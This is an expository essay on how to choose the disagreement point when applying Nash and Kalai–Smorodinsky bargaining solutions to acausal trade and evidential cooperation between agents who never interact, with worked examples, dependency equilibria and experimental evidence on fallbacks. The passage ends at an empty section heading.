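# Choosing the disagreement point for deals between agents who never interact

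## What is a disagreement point, and what is left of it when the parties never meet?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more agents can gain by cooperating, can do so in more than one way, and differ over which way is best. Game theorists describe such a problem with a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs the agents can jointly produce. The disagreement point, or baseline, is the combination that a bargaining rule treats as the outcome if there is no deal. A buyer and a seller haggling over a house have an obvious baseline, in which the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money.

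Agents who cannot meet, signal or observe each other have no obvious disagreement point, because they never hold talks whose failure could show what happens without a deal. Some decision theorists hold that such agents can still have reason to act partly for each other's benefit, because each can predict the other or expects similar agents to reason alike. They would then have to decide how to divide the gains, and the usual ways of doing that start from a disagreement point.

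### The bargaining problem

The modern theory begins with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash plotted every feasible pair of payoffs on a plane, with one axis for each party. The upper right edge of this region is the Pareto frontier, where one party can gain only if the other loses. The parties may also randomise. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each party an expected payoff equal to the average of its two payoffs, so the region has no dents.

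Nash's answer to the problem, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the solution is the pair (x, y) with the largest value of (x − d₁)(y − d₂), among the outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. Nash illustrated the rule with two barterers, Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the values Nash assigned to these goods, Bill should give Jack everything except the box and receive everything except the hat. Compared with not trading, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other trade has a higher product.

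The justification for the product rule is a theorem, set out by Kıbrıs (2008) in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, that it is the only rule to meet four conditions. First, the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. Second, parties in symmetric positions get equal payoffs. Third, rescaling a party's utilities does not change which outcome is chosen. Fourth, if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other outcomes are removed.

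The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0,0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1,1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an outcome into (1,1) would yield a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose frontier is the line on which payoffs add up to 2. In the larger set, (1,1) is the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient, and by the fourth condition it remains the answer when the set shrinks back. The theorem takes the disagreement point as given, and none of the four conditions helps find it.

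A theorist also needs a disagreement point because utilities have no natural zero. As Nash noted, if a utility function u represents an agent's preferences, including those among gambles, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. If two people can split 20 units in any proportion, the product of their payoffs is largest when each gets 10. If we then add 10 to every number on the first person's scale, that person's preferences don't change, but the product is now largest when the first person gets 5 of the 20 units and the second gets 15. Measuring each person's gain over their disagreement payoff avoids this problem, because the added constant appears in both payoffs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Nash therefore set the utility of not cooperating to zero.

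In the barter example, the disagreement point is plainly that Bill and Jack each keep the property they started with. Nash restricted the 1950 paper to cases of this kind, in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

### Trade without contact

Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each copy would therefore get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But the copies run the same code on the same input, so they will make the same choice, and either both get 3 or both get 1.

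An agent that follows evidential decision theory ranks each act by the payoff it should expect on learning that it will perform that act. Let q be the agent's probability that the other player's choice will match its own. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has one of q + 4(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q exceeds two thirds, which can happen if the players are similar enough, even if they aren't exact copies.

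Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects of its act. The players are isolated, so the chance p that the other cooperates is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 3p + 1, so defecting is better at every value of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation between such twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about what the other player will do but does not influence it. The causal view has many defenders, and an agent who holds it in this standard form has no deal to make here and so needs no baseline. Other theories agree with the evidential one. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes among them some variants of causal decision theory and functional decision theory, on which an agent treats its choice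 as the output of a procedure that others may also be running.

How to divide the gains from cooperation matters little for copies in a symmetric game, but it matters more when the agents want different things. A sufficiently large universe probably contains civilisations too far apart ever to exchange signals, and some of their members may reason much as people on Earth do but have different values. Agents in two such civilisations could each devote part of their own region's resources to the other's goals. If similar reasoning leads both to do this, both can benefit when, for example, goals have diminishing returns within a region. After a certain amount of effort on its own goals, an agent can do more good by the other's values than it gives up by its own.

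Acausal trade is the general term for mutually beneficial action by agents with no causal contact, each acting on a prediction of, or correlation with, the other. Writers usually have in mind a version in which each agent simulates the other and cooperates if it predicts cooperation in return. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies instead on agents reasoning similarly, so that each takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that others like it are deciding the same. The idea goes back to Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Treutlein thinks that humans might manage ECL and that mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, but sees no principled line between the two. The literature is small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists most of it. The centre hosted some of the early work but no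 longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

### What a disagreement point does, with and without a table

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point describes what happens if talks break down, sets the least each party will accept, and fixes the point from which the parties measure their gains. One pair of payoffs need not do all three. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 100 together and earn nothing while they argue, and the worker could leave for a job worth 30. If the worker's disagreement payoff is 30, the Nash solution gives the worker 65. If the disagreement point is instead the stalemate in which both earn nothing, they split the 100 equally, and the other job makes no difference because the worker prefers 50 to 30. The other job would matter only if it paid more than 50, and then only as the minimum the worker would accept.

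Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish the deadlock point, which is the stalemate, from the breakdown point, which is the outcome after somebody walks out. Economists have often confused the two. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, objected that modellers had "naively" used outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their analysis implied that an outside option affects the final deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it, and this prediction performed well against the conventional one in their experiment.

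A modeller can choose the disagreement point by looking at how the parties bargain. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two models in which parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might collapse. As this pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome in both models approaches the Nash solution, provided that the disagreement point suits the bargaining process.

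Agents in sealed universes have no bargaining process for the disagreement point to describe, so its descriptive role is the first to be lost. They can't reach a stalemate or walk out of a meeting. There may be a fact about what each would have done had it never thought of cooperating, but neither will ever observe what the other would have done.

When the parties never meet, the disagreement point still sets a floor on what each will accept, but a weaker one. Kıbrıs notes that in ordinary bargaining an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing. An agent in a sealed universe cannot do that, because its refusal settles only its own action. The distant agent may have predicted the refusal, may refuse too because it reasons the same way, or may cooperate regardless. The floor therefore depends on what each agent expects. Treutlein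 holds that a rational agent will stay out of any compromise from which it expects to lose, compared with what it believes would happen otherwise.

When the parties never meet, the disagreement point is still needed to measure their gains. The product of those gains cannot be calculated until someone specifies the disagreement payoffs, but the events from which a modeller would normally infer those payoffs don't occur.

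### Why keep a bargaining model at all?

Treutlein's first reason is that the agents have to arrive at some particular compromise, even if the choice is left implicit. Oesterheld had argued that, to get the full gains, everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. Treutlein proves a similar result for a broad class of cases but objects to setting the weights by a formula, such as one that equalises the variance of each agent's utilities. In a two-player counterexample, both players get 0 if they pursue their own values, while the formula selects an outcome that gives one of them 3 and the other −1. The objection is sound, but it relies on an assumed baseline, since the player who gets −1 is worse off only compared with what would happen without the compromise.

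Equilibrium analysis narrows the choice very little. Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, which are joint beliefs about everyone's actions under which each action taken has the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Any outcome that leaves some agents better off and none worse off than if they had each pursued their own values can be such an equilibrium, so a great many divisions qualify.

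Treutlein also hopes that a bargaining solution can serve as a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. If humans adopt a simple rule based on plausible axioms, similar agents elsewhere may well find the same one. Treutlein calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility and offers no formal analysis to support it. Even if the judgement is right about the product rule, two agents who adopt that rule still have to choose the same baseline.

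ECL's similarity to acausal trade is a further reason to imagine a negotiation, as one way for an agent to think through its choice. To use that choice as evidence, the agent needs beliefs about what the others will do given each of its options, and the others are trying to work out the same about it. It therefore cannot settle its beliefs before it starts choosing, because some of the choosing happens while it forms them. Max Daniel, commenting on an earlier draft, linked this circularity to doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

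As Treutlein acknowledges, none of these reasons yields a disagreement point. ECL consists only of choosing an action based on a joint belief, so it is unclear what should count as the outcome without a compromise. Treutlein adds that anyone who models ECL, with or without bargaining theory, has to decide what the agents would do by default.

### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben live in separate universes, and no signal can pass between them. Each cares about what happens in both universes, and each has four options. In every pair below, the first number is what the option gives Ann and the second is what it gives Ben.

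| | Serve own values | Compromise | Serve the other's values | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's options | (6,0) | (5,5) | (0,10) | (5,−5) |
| Ben's options | (0,6) | (5,5) | (10,0) | (−2,3) |

Their values are additive, meaning that an agent's total payoff is the sum of what each agent's action contributes to it. If Ann compromises while Ben serves his own values, Ann gets 5 + 0 = 5 and Ben gets 5 + 6 = 11. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible across all universes has additive values, but someone who cares about average well-being does not, because the worth of one universe's contribution then depends on what the others contain. With additive values, Ann can rank her own four options by what they contribute to her payoff without knowing what Ben does. But her total payoff still depends on Ben, who can give her 10 or take away 2 without her consent, so Nash's simple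 case, in which each party can fall back on its own property, does not apply.

The Pareto frontier starts at (16,0), where both agents serve Ann. The move that gives Ben the most for each unit Ann loses is Ann's move from (6,0) to (5,5). It lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 5, so the next corner is (15,5). Ann can then move from (5,5) to (0,10), and Ben from (10,0) to (5,5). Each of these moves lowers Ann's payoff by 5 and raises Ben's by 5, and together they lead to (5,15). Finally, Ben moves from (5,5) to (0,6), which lowers Ann's payoff by 5 and raises his by only 1, and the frontier ends at (0,16). Since the agents may mix their options, every point on the straight lines between these corners is feasible too.

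No efficient deal includes the hostile options, since each is worse for both agents than serving one's own values. They can affect the deal only by changing the baseline.

Ann and Ben can both gain from compromise. If both serve their own values they end at (6,6), and if both compromise they reach (10,10). But the payoffs add up to 20 at every point on the line from (15,5) to (5,15), so maximising the unweighted sum does not determine which point to choose. Weighting Ann's payoff slightly more heavily moves the best point all the way to (15,5), and weighting Ben's slightly more heavily moves it to (5,15). Maximising the unweighted sum also fails to coordinate their actions. Ann might compromise while Ben serves her values entirely, each correctly maximising the sum, and they would land on (15,5) without either having intended it.

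Given a disagreement point, the Nash solution would pick one point on the frontier. Several baselines could serve as the disagreement point. The selfish baseline is the payoff each agent gets when both do what is best by their own values and treat the other's action as independent of their own. The worst-case baseline is the payoff each agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The threat point is the payoff each agent gets when both pick their no-deal actions to improve their share of the deal. The prior-based baseline is the payoff each agent would expect from a partner drawn at random from a population, before it knows anything about its actual partner.

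## How does the baseline change who gets what?

The effect of the baseline is easiest to work out on the middle stretch of Ann and Ben's frontier, from (15,5) to (5,15). Their payoffs add up to 20 there, so one loses a unit for each unit the other gains.

### The split on a straight frontier

Suppose that payoffs on a straight stretch add up to S and that the baseline is (d₁, d₂). If Ann gets x, Ben gets S − x, and the Nash solution is the x that maximises (x − d₁)(S − x − d₂). The two factors are Ann's gain and Ben's gain over the baseline. Their sum is S − d₁ − d₂ whatever x is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each agent therefore gets its baseline payoff plus half of the surplus:

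Ann gets (S + d₁ − d₂)/2, and Ben gets (S − d₁ + d₂)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between the two baseline payoffs. Adding 3 to both changes nothing. Raising Ann's by 1 moves half a unit from Ben to Ann, and so does lowering Ben's by 1.

With a total of S = 20, the baseline (6,6) gives Ann and Ben 10 each, while the baseline (5,1) gives Ann 12 and Ben 8. Ann's baseline payoff is 1 lower at (5,1), which lowers her share by 0.5, but Ben's is 5 lower, which raises her share by 2.5. Changing the baseline therefore moves 2 units from Ben to Ann without changing the total.

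The halves come from treating the agents alike. Some modellers instead give one side a larger share θ of the surplus to represent greater bargaining power. Ann then gets d₁ + θ(S − d₁ − d₂), so she gains 1 − θ from raising her own baseline by one unit and θ from lowering Ben's by one unit. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that the two effects still add up to one. If Ann's share were 70 per cent, she would gain more than twice as much from lowering Ben's baseline as from raising her own by the same amount. In ordinary bargaining, one side might have more power because it is more patient. Agents who never negotiate face no delays, so equal shares are the natural starting assumption.

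### Kinks and curves

The formula holds only while its answer stays on the straight stretch. If Ben's baseline stays at 1, Ann's payoff increases by half a unit for each unit her baseline rises, until her baseline reaches 11 and the solution is the corner (15,5). The solution stays there until her baseline passes 14.2, because each further unit for Ann would take 5 from Ben and lower the product of their gains. At a baseline of (12,1), for example, the corner gives gains of 3 and 4, with a product of 12. Half a unit more for Ann would make the gains 3.5 and 1.5, with a product of 5.25. Agents can therefore disagree about the baseline and still agree on the deal if both baselines lead to the same kink. Ann and Ben cannot settle their difference this way, because the baselines (6,6) and (5,1) both lead to points well away from the corner.

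Many frontiers are curved throughout, such as those in Treutlein's model of two types of agent who divide resources between each other's goals with diminishing returns. At the Nash solution on a curve, a small step along the frontier raises one agent's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Equivalently, the ratio of Ben's gain to Ann's equals the amount Ben loses per unit Ann gains from such a step.

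If the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 10 and the baseline is (0,0), the Nash solution gives each agent about 7.07. If Ann's baseline rises to 3.5, the solution moves to (8,6), where the gains are 4.5 and 6, and at that point Ben loses four thirds of a unit for each unit Ann gains. Ann's payoff rises by only 0.93, compared with 1.75 on a straight frontier with equal trade-offs, because each further unit for her on the curve takes more from Ben. Under the Nash solution, raising an agent's own baseline by one unit never raises that agent's payoff by more than half a unit, and on a curved frontier the increase is smaller.

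The difference between the baseline payoffs also no longer determines the solution. The baseline (5,2) also leads to (8,6), with gains of 3 and 4, although Ann's baseline payoff exceeds Ben's by 3 rather than the earlier 3.5. Both baselines lie on a straight line through (8,6), and moving the baseline along that line towards the solution doesn't change the solution.

### More than two agents

Better fallbacks help their owners under other rules too. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) held the feasible set fixed and raised one agent's disagreement payoff and no one else's. That agent's payoff goes up under the best-known bargaining solutions, including Nash's, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone an equal gain over the baseline. The economist Bossert describes the weaker of Thomson's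 two conditions as requiring only that the agent not lose, which allows for kinks in the boundary of the feasible set.

Thomson's stronger condition is that nobody else should gain. This follows for two agents on a frontier, because Ben loses whenever Ann gains, but it can fail for three. Suppose three agents divide 30 units of resources between two projects. Two of the agents are allies who value only the first project, and the third values only the second. Each unit spent on a project is worth one unit to everyone who values it. If all three baselines are zero, the Nash solution puts 20 units into the first project and 10 into the second. If one ally instead has a private fallback worth 16, the solution shifts to 24 and 6, and the other ally gains 4 although its own baseline is still zero. ECL could involve many agents, some with overlapping values, so an agent might benefit from higher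 baselines for others who want the same things.

The egalitarian solution avoids this side effect, and *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a strict version of the condition, with other axioms, to single out weighted forms of that solution. In the three-agent case, however, equal gains would give each agent 7, even though the 23 units in the first project could give the second ally 23 without leaving the others with less.

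A better fallback can hurt an agent if the others can make a deal without it. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied groups in which a failed round of voting may end the talks and leave each member with a fixed fallback payoff. If a deal needs unanimous consent, members with higher fallbacks do better in equilibrium. If it needs only a majority, a member's expected payoff falls as its fallback rises, either throughout or after a certain point, because the others would have to offer that member more and so build a majority without it. Distant agents don't vote, but Treutlein thinks it plausible that a subgroup of cooperators would form its own compromise if its members gained more that way. An agent who demands a lot because of a high baseline is an obvious one to leave out.

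### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main rival to Nash's rule in 1975. Their solution uses the frontier, the baseline, and the most each agent could get without pushing the other below its baseline. It gives each agent the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

From the baseline (6,6), Ann and Ben could each get at most 14. Their greatest possible gains are equal, so they end at (10,10), as under Nash's rule. From (5,1), Ben could get at most 15, a gain of 14. Ann could get at most 15.8, a gain of 10.8, because beyond the corner (15,5) Ben loses 5 units for each one she gains. Giving each of them the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, about 56 per cent, leaves Ann with 11.1 and Ben with 8.9. Switching the baseline from (6,6) to (5,1) therefore gives Ann 1.1 more under this rule and 2 more under Nash's.

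If the whole frontier were a straight line of this kind, both agents would have the same greatest possible gain and the two rules would agree. Anbarci and Feltovich note that every well-known solution gives the same split when risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum of money. The choice of rule therefore matters in the Ann and Ben example only because the frontier bends near its ends. Treutlein reviews both solutions as ways of choosing a compromise in ECL. An agent who preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still have to supply a baseline, both to measure the gains and to find the greatest possible ones.

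### Does a fallback count if nobody would use it?

All of this assumes that a better fallback gets its owner a better deal, even if the owner would never use it. Economists call this "split the difference", because each party gets its fallback plus half of what remains. The rival rule, "deal me out", ignores fallbacks unless a party would do better by leaving, and then gives that party just enough to stay.

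The employer and worker can produce 100 together. If the worker's other job pays 30, the worker gets 65 under split the difference and 50 under deal me out. Once the other job pays more than 50, each further unit it pays raises the worker's payoff by half a unit under split the difference and by a full unit under deal me out.

Each rule suits a different way for talks to fail, and the alternating-offer models that Binmore and colleagues published in 1986 help to explain why. Suppose that after every rejected offer there is a 10 per cent chance that talks collapse, leaving the worker with a job that pays 30 and the employer with nothing. Let x be the worker's payoff when the worker makes the offer and y the worker's payoff when the employer does. Each side offers the other exactly what the other could expect from refusing, so y = 0.1 × 30 + 0.9x and 100 − x = 0.9(100 − y). The solution is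 x ≈ 66.8 and y ≈ 63.2, and as the chance of collapse shrinks towards zero, both approach 65, the result of splitting the difference. The worker's other job affects every offer because any rejection could leave both sides with their fallbacks.

Now suppose that talks never collapse by chance, that delay slightly hurts both sides, and that the worker may quit. The employer can ignore a threat to leave for 30, because the worker would give up about 50 by leaving.

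Like the worker's right to quit, Ann's baseline of serving her own values is something she can choose, rather than something an accident forces on her. If that makes it an outside option, the choice between (6,6) and (5,1) may not matter, since a deal at (10,10) gives both agents more than either baseline does. But the deal-me-out rule also needs a deadlock point, the payoffs while talks drag on, to determine what the deal would be without the fallbacks. Ann and Ben never hold talks, and setting their deadlock payoffs at zero would be arbitrary because utilities have no natural zero. Ben also lacks the employer's reason for ignoring an empty threat to quit, which is that the employer can wait to see whether the worker really leaves, while Ben can't wait to see what Ann does.

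In another respect, the baseline is more like a collapse of talks. Ann may be wrong about Ben, who may reason differently or apply another rule, and neither of them can remove that risk. The argument for splitting the difference would carry over from the first model if every such failure returned both agents to the baseline, but a failure may be one-sided. If Ann compromises and Ben serves his own values, the payoffs are (5,11), which is neither (6,6) nor (5,1). Treutlein's model keeps the standard definition of the disagreement point, which treats it as a collapse of talks. The split formula depends on that reading, but the agents' isolation does not establish it.

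Some games in which the players cannot negotiate come closer to Ann and Ben's position. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Proulx and colleagues, 1995) describes one in which one player claims part of a cake while the other simultaneously either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment. If the second player opts out, the first gets nothing. If the cake is worth 10 and opting out pays 4, the second player does better to opt out whenever she expects a claim above 6. She has to decide before she sees the claim, so her expectations alone can prevent a deal, even when her fallback is worth less than half the cake.

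*Honesty and Informal Agreements* extends both rules to players who agree on how to play a game but face no material sanction if they break their word. The temptation to break it then affects whether a player is willing to take part, and modellers must decide separately whether it also affects how the players divide the gains. Ann and Ben could also defect without punishment, so their baseline could likewise limit the deals they accept without determining how they share the surplus.

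### How people respond to their fallbacks

Experiments can show which of these rules people follow when they bargain, but the subjects in all of these experiments interacted. Each knew they had a partner, and the partner's proposal or demand directly affected what the subject earned, so the results apply only by analogy to agents who never interact.

The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, which favoured "deal me out", concerned options that a bargainer could choose to take. Later researchers measured how far agreements move when the payoffs from failing to agree change. Under the split formula, the sizes of the effects of one's own fallback and the other side's should add up to one.

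Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew each subject's disagreement payoff at random, between 5 and 45 per cent of the amount being divided. Subjects responded to changes in these payoffs about half as much as the theory predicts. Risk aversion could not explain the shortfall within standard models, but a simple model in which people also care about their partner's payoff could.

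Perhaps subjects ignore a fallback that they owe to luck. In their 2017 study, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string. Some received shorter strings than others, which made large differences in earnings likely. Pairs then bargained over £10. Half of the subjects made a single demand at the same time as their partner. If the two demands totalled £10 or less, both people got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got their fallbacks. The other half had two minutes to exchange proposals but could send no other messages. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person's fallback was worth more than £5, so that person would have earned less from an equal split than from the fallback.

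The table gives the response to fallbacks as a fraction of the predicted response, across all pairs.

| | Both fallbacks at or below half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Two minutes of proposals | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Only the last figure is statistically compatible with the full response. Equal splits account for much of the gap. When neither fallback exceeded half the cake, equal splits made up 54 per cent of agreements under simultaneous demands and 42 per cent of those reached through proposals. When one fallback exceeded half, these shares dropped to 5 and 8 per cent.

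Neither rule fits these numbers. If people split the difference, all four would be 1. Deal me out predicts no response in the left column and a full response in the right. The observed response rises from left to right, as deal me out predicts, although among pairs exchanging proposals the rise is statistically clear only for those who reached agreement. But people also respond to fallbacks that they would never prefer to an equal split, and they respond far more when they can exchange proposals.

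The results of earlier experiments, which Anbarci and Feltovich review, vary just as widely. In Kahn and Murnighan's 1993 experiment, subjects showed between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted response, depending on the measure. In Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment, many pairs split the money equally even when one partner could have had about 80 per cent of it without a deal. Those pairs bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the agreement, which probably made it harder to insist on an advantage.

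People still don't follow Nash's rule when they can talk more freely. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, gave 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo up to 12 rounds of bargaining, each with a new partner. Each pair had five minutes to chat freely and divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each farmer would get without a deal.

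Equal earnings were the most common agreement, but the deal-me-out solution came closest on average to the agreements people reached. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly on this measure. In 5 of the 12 situations, an equal split gave one partner less than their fallback, and a significant fraction of pairs chose it anyway. Pairs rarely chose it when that partner had to give up 62 per cent or more of the fallback.

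Of these designs, the simultaneous-demand game is closest to Ann and Ben's position, because each player must guess what the other will do. Its players also responded least to their fallbacks. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating without proposals, which makes an equal split attractive because both players can expect it. Agents in separate universes would find it even harder to coordinate, so they might rely more on equality and less on baselines.

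The subjects, however, could tell which split was equal because they were dividing money. Navarro and Veszteg found that people aim for equal earnings when they can observe each other's payoffs, which conflicts with Nash's condition that rescaling one party's utilities should not change which deal is chosen. Ann and Ben have no common unit of value, and doubling every number on Ben's scale would turn the deal worth 10 to each of them into one worth 10 to her and 20 to him.

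## Should the baseline be what each agent would do if it ignored the other?

If Ann and Ben ignore each other, they end up at the selfish baseline of (6,6), from which the Nash solution gives each of them 10. "Selfish" here means only that each of them acts on their own values, so Ann could still care entirely about other people's welfare.

### Why this baseline is the natural first choice

Ann and Ben have additive values, so if they choose independently, (6,0) is Ann's best selfish choice whether Ben helps, ignores or harms her. Treutlein proves that this holds for any number of players, even if they are unsure of one another's values. In such a game the selfish outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing its own action alone.

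The one exception is when an agent's best selfish options are tied. Suppose Ann had another option that gave her 6 and gave Ben 4. She would have no selfish reason to prefer either option, and her baseline payoff would be 6 either way. But Ben's baseline would be 6 or 10, depending on her choice. With a baseline of 6 for Ben, they would get 10 each, while with a baseline of 10, Ann would get 8 and Ben 12.

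The selfish baseline also has a clear meaning for agents who cooperate only because their decisions are linked. If we remove the link and change nothing else, Ann's choice is no longer evidence about Ben's, so she should serve her own values under evidential decision theory, just as under causal decision theory. Treutlein considers this baseline the outcome that players would plausibly choose if their decisions did not depend on one another.

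### Dependency equilibria

A deal between Ann and Ben also has to be one that each could rationally carry out, given what it believes about the other. Treutlein tests this with the dependency equilibrium, which Spohn (2007) presented in *Dependency Equilibria* as a way to make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Standard game theory assumes that neither player's choice causes the other's or is evidence about it. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, keep the assumption about causation and drop the one about evidence.

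In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players assign probability ⅓ to both cooperating, ⅓ to both defecting, and ⅙ to each outcome in which only one cooperates. A player who learns that it will cooperate should think the other cooperates with probability ⅔, and so expects 3 × ⅔ = 2. A player who learns that it will defect should think the other cooperates with probability ⅓, and so expects 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2. Both actions have the same conditional expected payoff, so the belief is a dependency equilibrium.

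Cooperation with certainty is harder to test, because a player cannot calculate its expected payoff if it defects when defection has probability zero. Spohn deals with this by taking limits. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Each player's expected payoff is then 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. These payoffs stay the same as the probability of defection shrinks towards zero, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

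Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect regardless gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs and found a continuous curve of equilibria from joint cooperation to joint defection. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Casual Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, picked out joint cooperation as the Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

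Cooperation may not be an equilibrium even when all players are certain to make the same choice. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players is equally likely to have either of two value systems. A cooperator produces 2 units for each value system, and a defector produces 3 for its own and none for the other. Each player expects 4 units for its own values if both cooperate and 4.5 if both defect, because the other player may share its values and produce another 3. Both therefore defect, and there is no deal to which a baseline could apply. With ten other players instead of one, a cooperator expects 22 units and a defector 18, so cooperation becomes possible.

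For Ann and Ben, the deal at (10,10) passes the test. Suppose both will almost certainly compromise, with a small chance that both serve their own values instead. If Ann learns that she will not compromise, she should expect Ben not to compromise either, and can then get at most 6. Compromising gives her 10, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. Treutlein's general proof uses the same construction, pairing any departure from the deal with selfish play by everyone else. The Nash solution computed from the selfish baseline is therefore always a dependency equilibrium.

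This shows that the deal is coherent, but it gives little reason to prefer the selfish baseline to its rivals. The split of 12 and 8 that follows from the baseline (5,1) is coherent by the same construction, and Treutlein proves that the Nash solution computed from the threat point is too. Even (5,15) is coherent, although it gives Ann less than she would get if both agents were selfish. Each agent only has to believe that its own refusal would coincide with hostile behaviour by the other, because refusing would then leave Ann with at most 4 and Ben with at most 1.

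Counting the conditions shows how permissive the concept is. A joint belief about two players with four options each has 15 probabilities that can vary freely. If every option has some chance of being taken, all of a player's options must have the same conditional expected payoff. That imposes three conditions per player, so the equilibria typically form a nine-dimensional set, whereas such a game usually has only a finite number of Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate concept, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another. Two players have only one possible link, however, so for Ann and Ben the intermediate concept reduces to one of the other two.

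The concept also requires all players to hold the same joint belief. Treutlein considers this too strong an assumption unless something forces the beliefs to agree, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict, obtains Spohn's equilibria by adding a correlation device, a source of signals that coordinates the players' choices. Ann and Ben have no such device, so their similar reasoning would have to coordinate their choices instead.

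### In what sense is the other absent?

What Ann would get without a deal depends on which alternative we imagine. Ben might exist but reason independently of her, he might not exist at all, or he might make deals with everyone except her. In the original example, Ann gets the same payoff whether Ben reasons independently or doesn't exist, because a selfish Ben contributes nothing to it.

The choice of baseline matters if selfish actions have side effects. Suppose that Ben's selfish option is (2,6) instead of (0,6), perhaps because he fills his universe with music that Ann also values. If the baseline is what happens when both agents exist and choose independently, it is (8,6), and the Nash solution gives Ann 11 and Ben 9. If each agent's baseline is instead what it would get if the other did not exist, Ann loses the music, the baseline is (6,6), and they get 10 each. Ben does better under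 the second baseline because the music counts as part of what he brings to the deal, rather than as something Ann would have had anyway.

Treutlein's arguments support the baseline with independent agents, which has the advantage that it could occur. The non-existence baseline combines Ann's payoff in a world without Ben with Ben's payoff in a world without Ann, and no single world contains both. It also requires Ann to put a value on an empty universe. The calculation above set that value at zero, but if she valued it at 1, the baseline would be (7,6) and the split would be 10.5 and 9.5.

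Sometimes no deal can match a non-existence baseline. Suppose Ben's mere presence bothers Ann, so that each of his original options gives her 12 less. She would get 6 if he did not exist, but no combination of their actions can now give her more than 4. If the baseline is instead what happens when the agents ignore each other, Ann's baseline payoff falls by 12, to −6. Her other payoffs fall by the same amount, so the Nash solution still has both agents compromise.

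If Ann and Ben are the only agents, a Ben who deals with everyone but Ann has no one to deal with, so he acts independently. But suppose that without Ann, Ben would make a deal with a third agent, Cora, to replace the music with something Ann doesn't care about. This would weaken Ann's claim by lowering her baseline payoff from 8 to 6 and raising Ben's above 6, since he would not deal with Cora at a loss.

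This may be the most realistic way to imagine an agent's absence from ECL, because one refusal among many agents would not obviously stop the rest from cooperating. Whether they would continue depends on how strongly Ann's refusal suggests that they would refuse too. Treutlein doubts the selfish baseline mainly because of a three-agent case in which two agents cooperate at the third's expense.

### Small differences in taste

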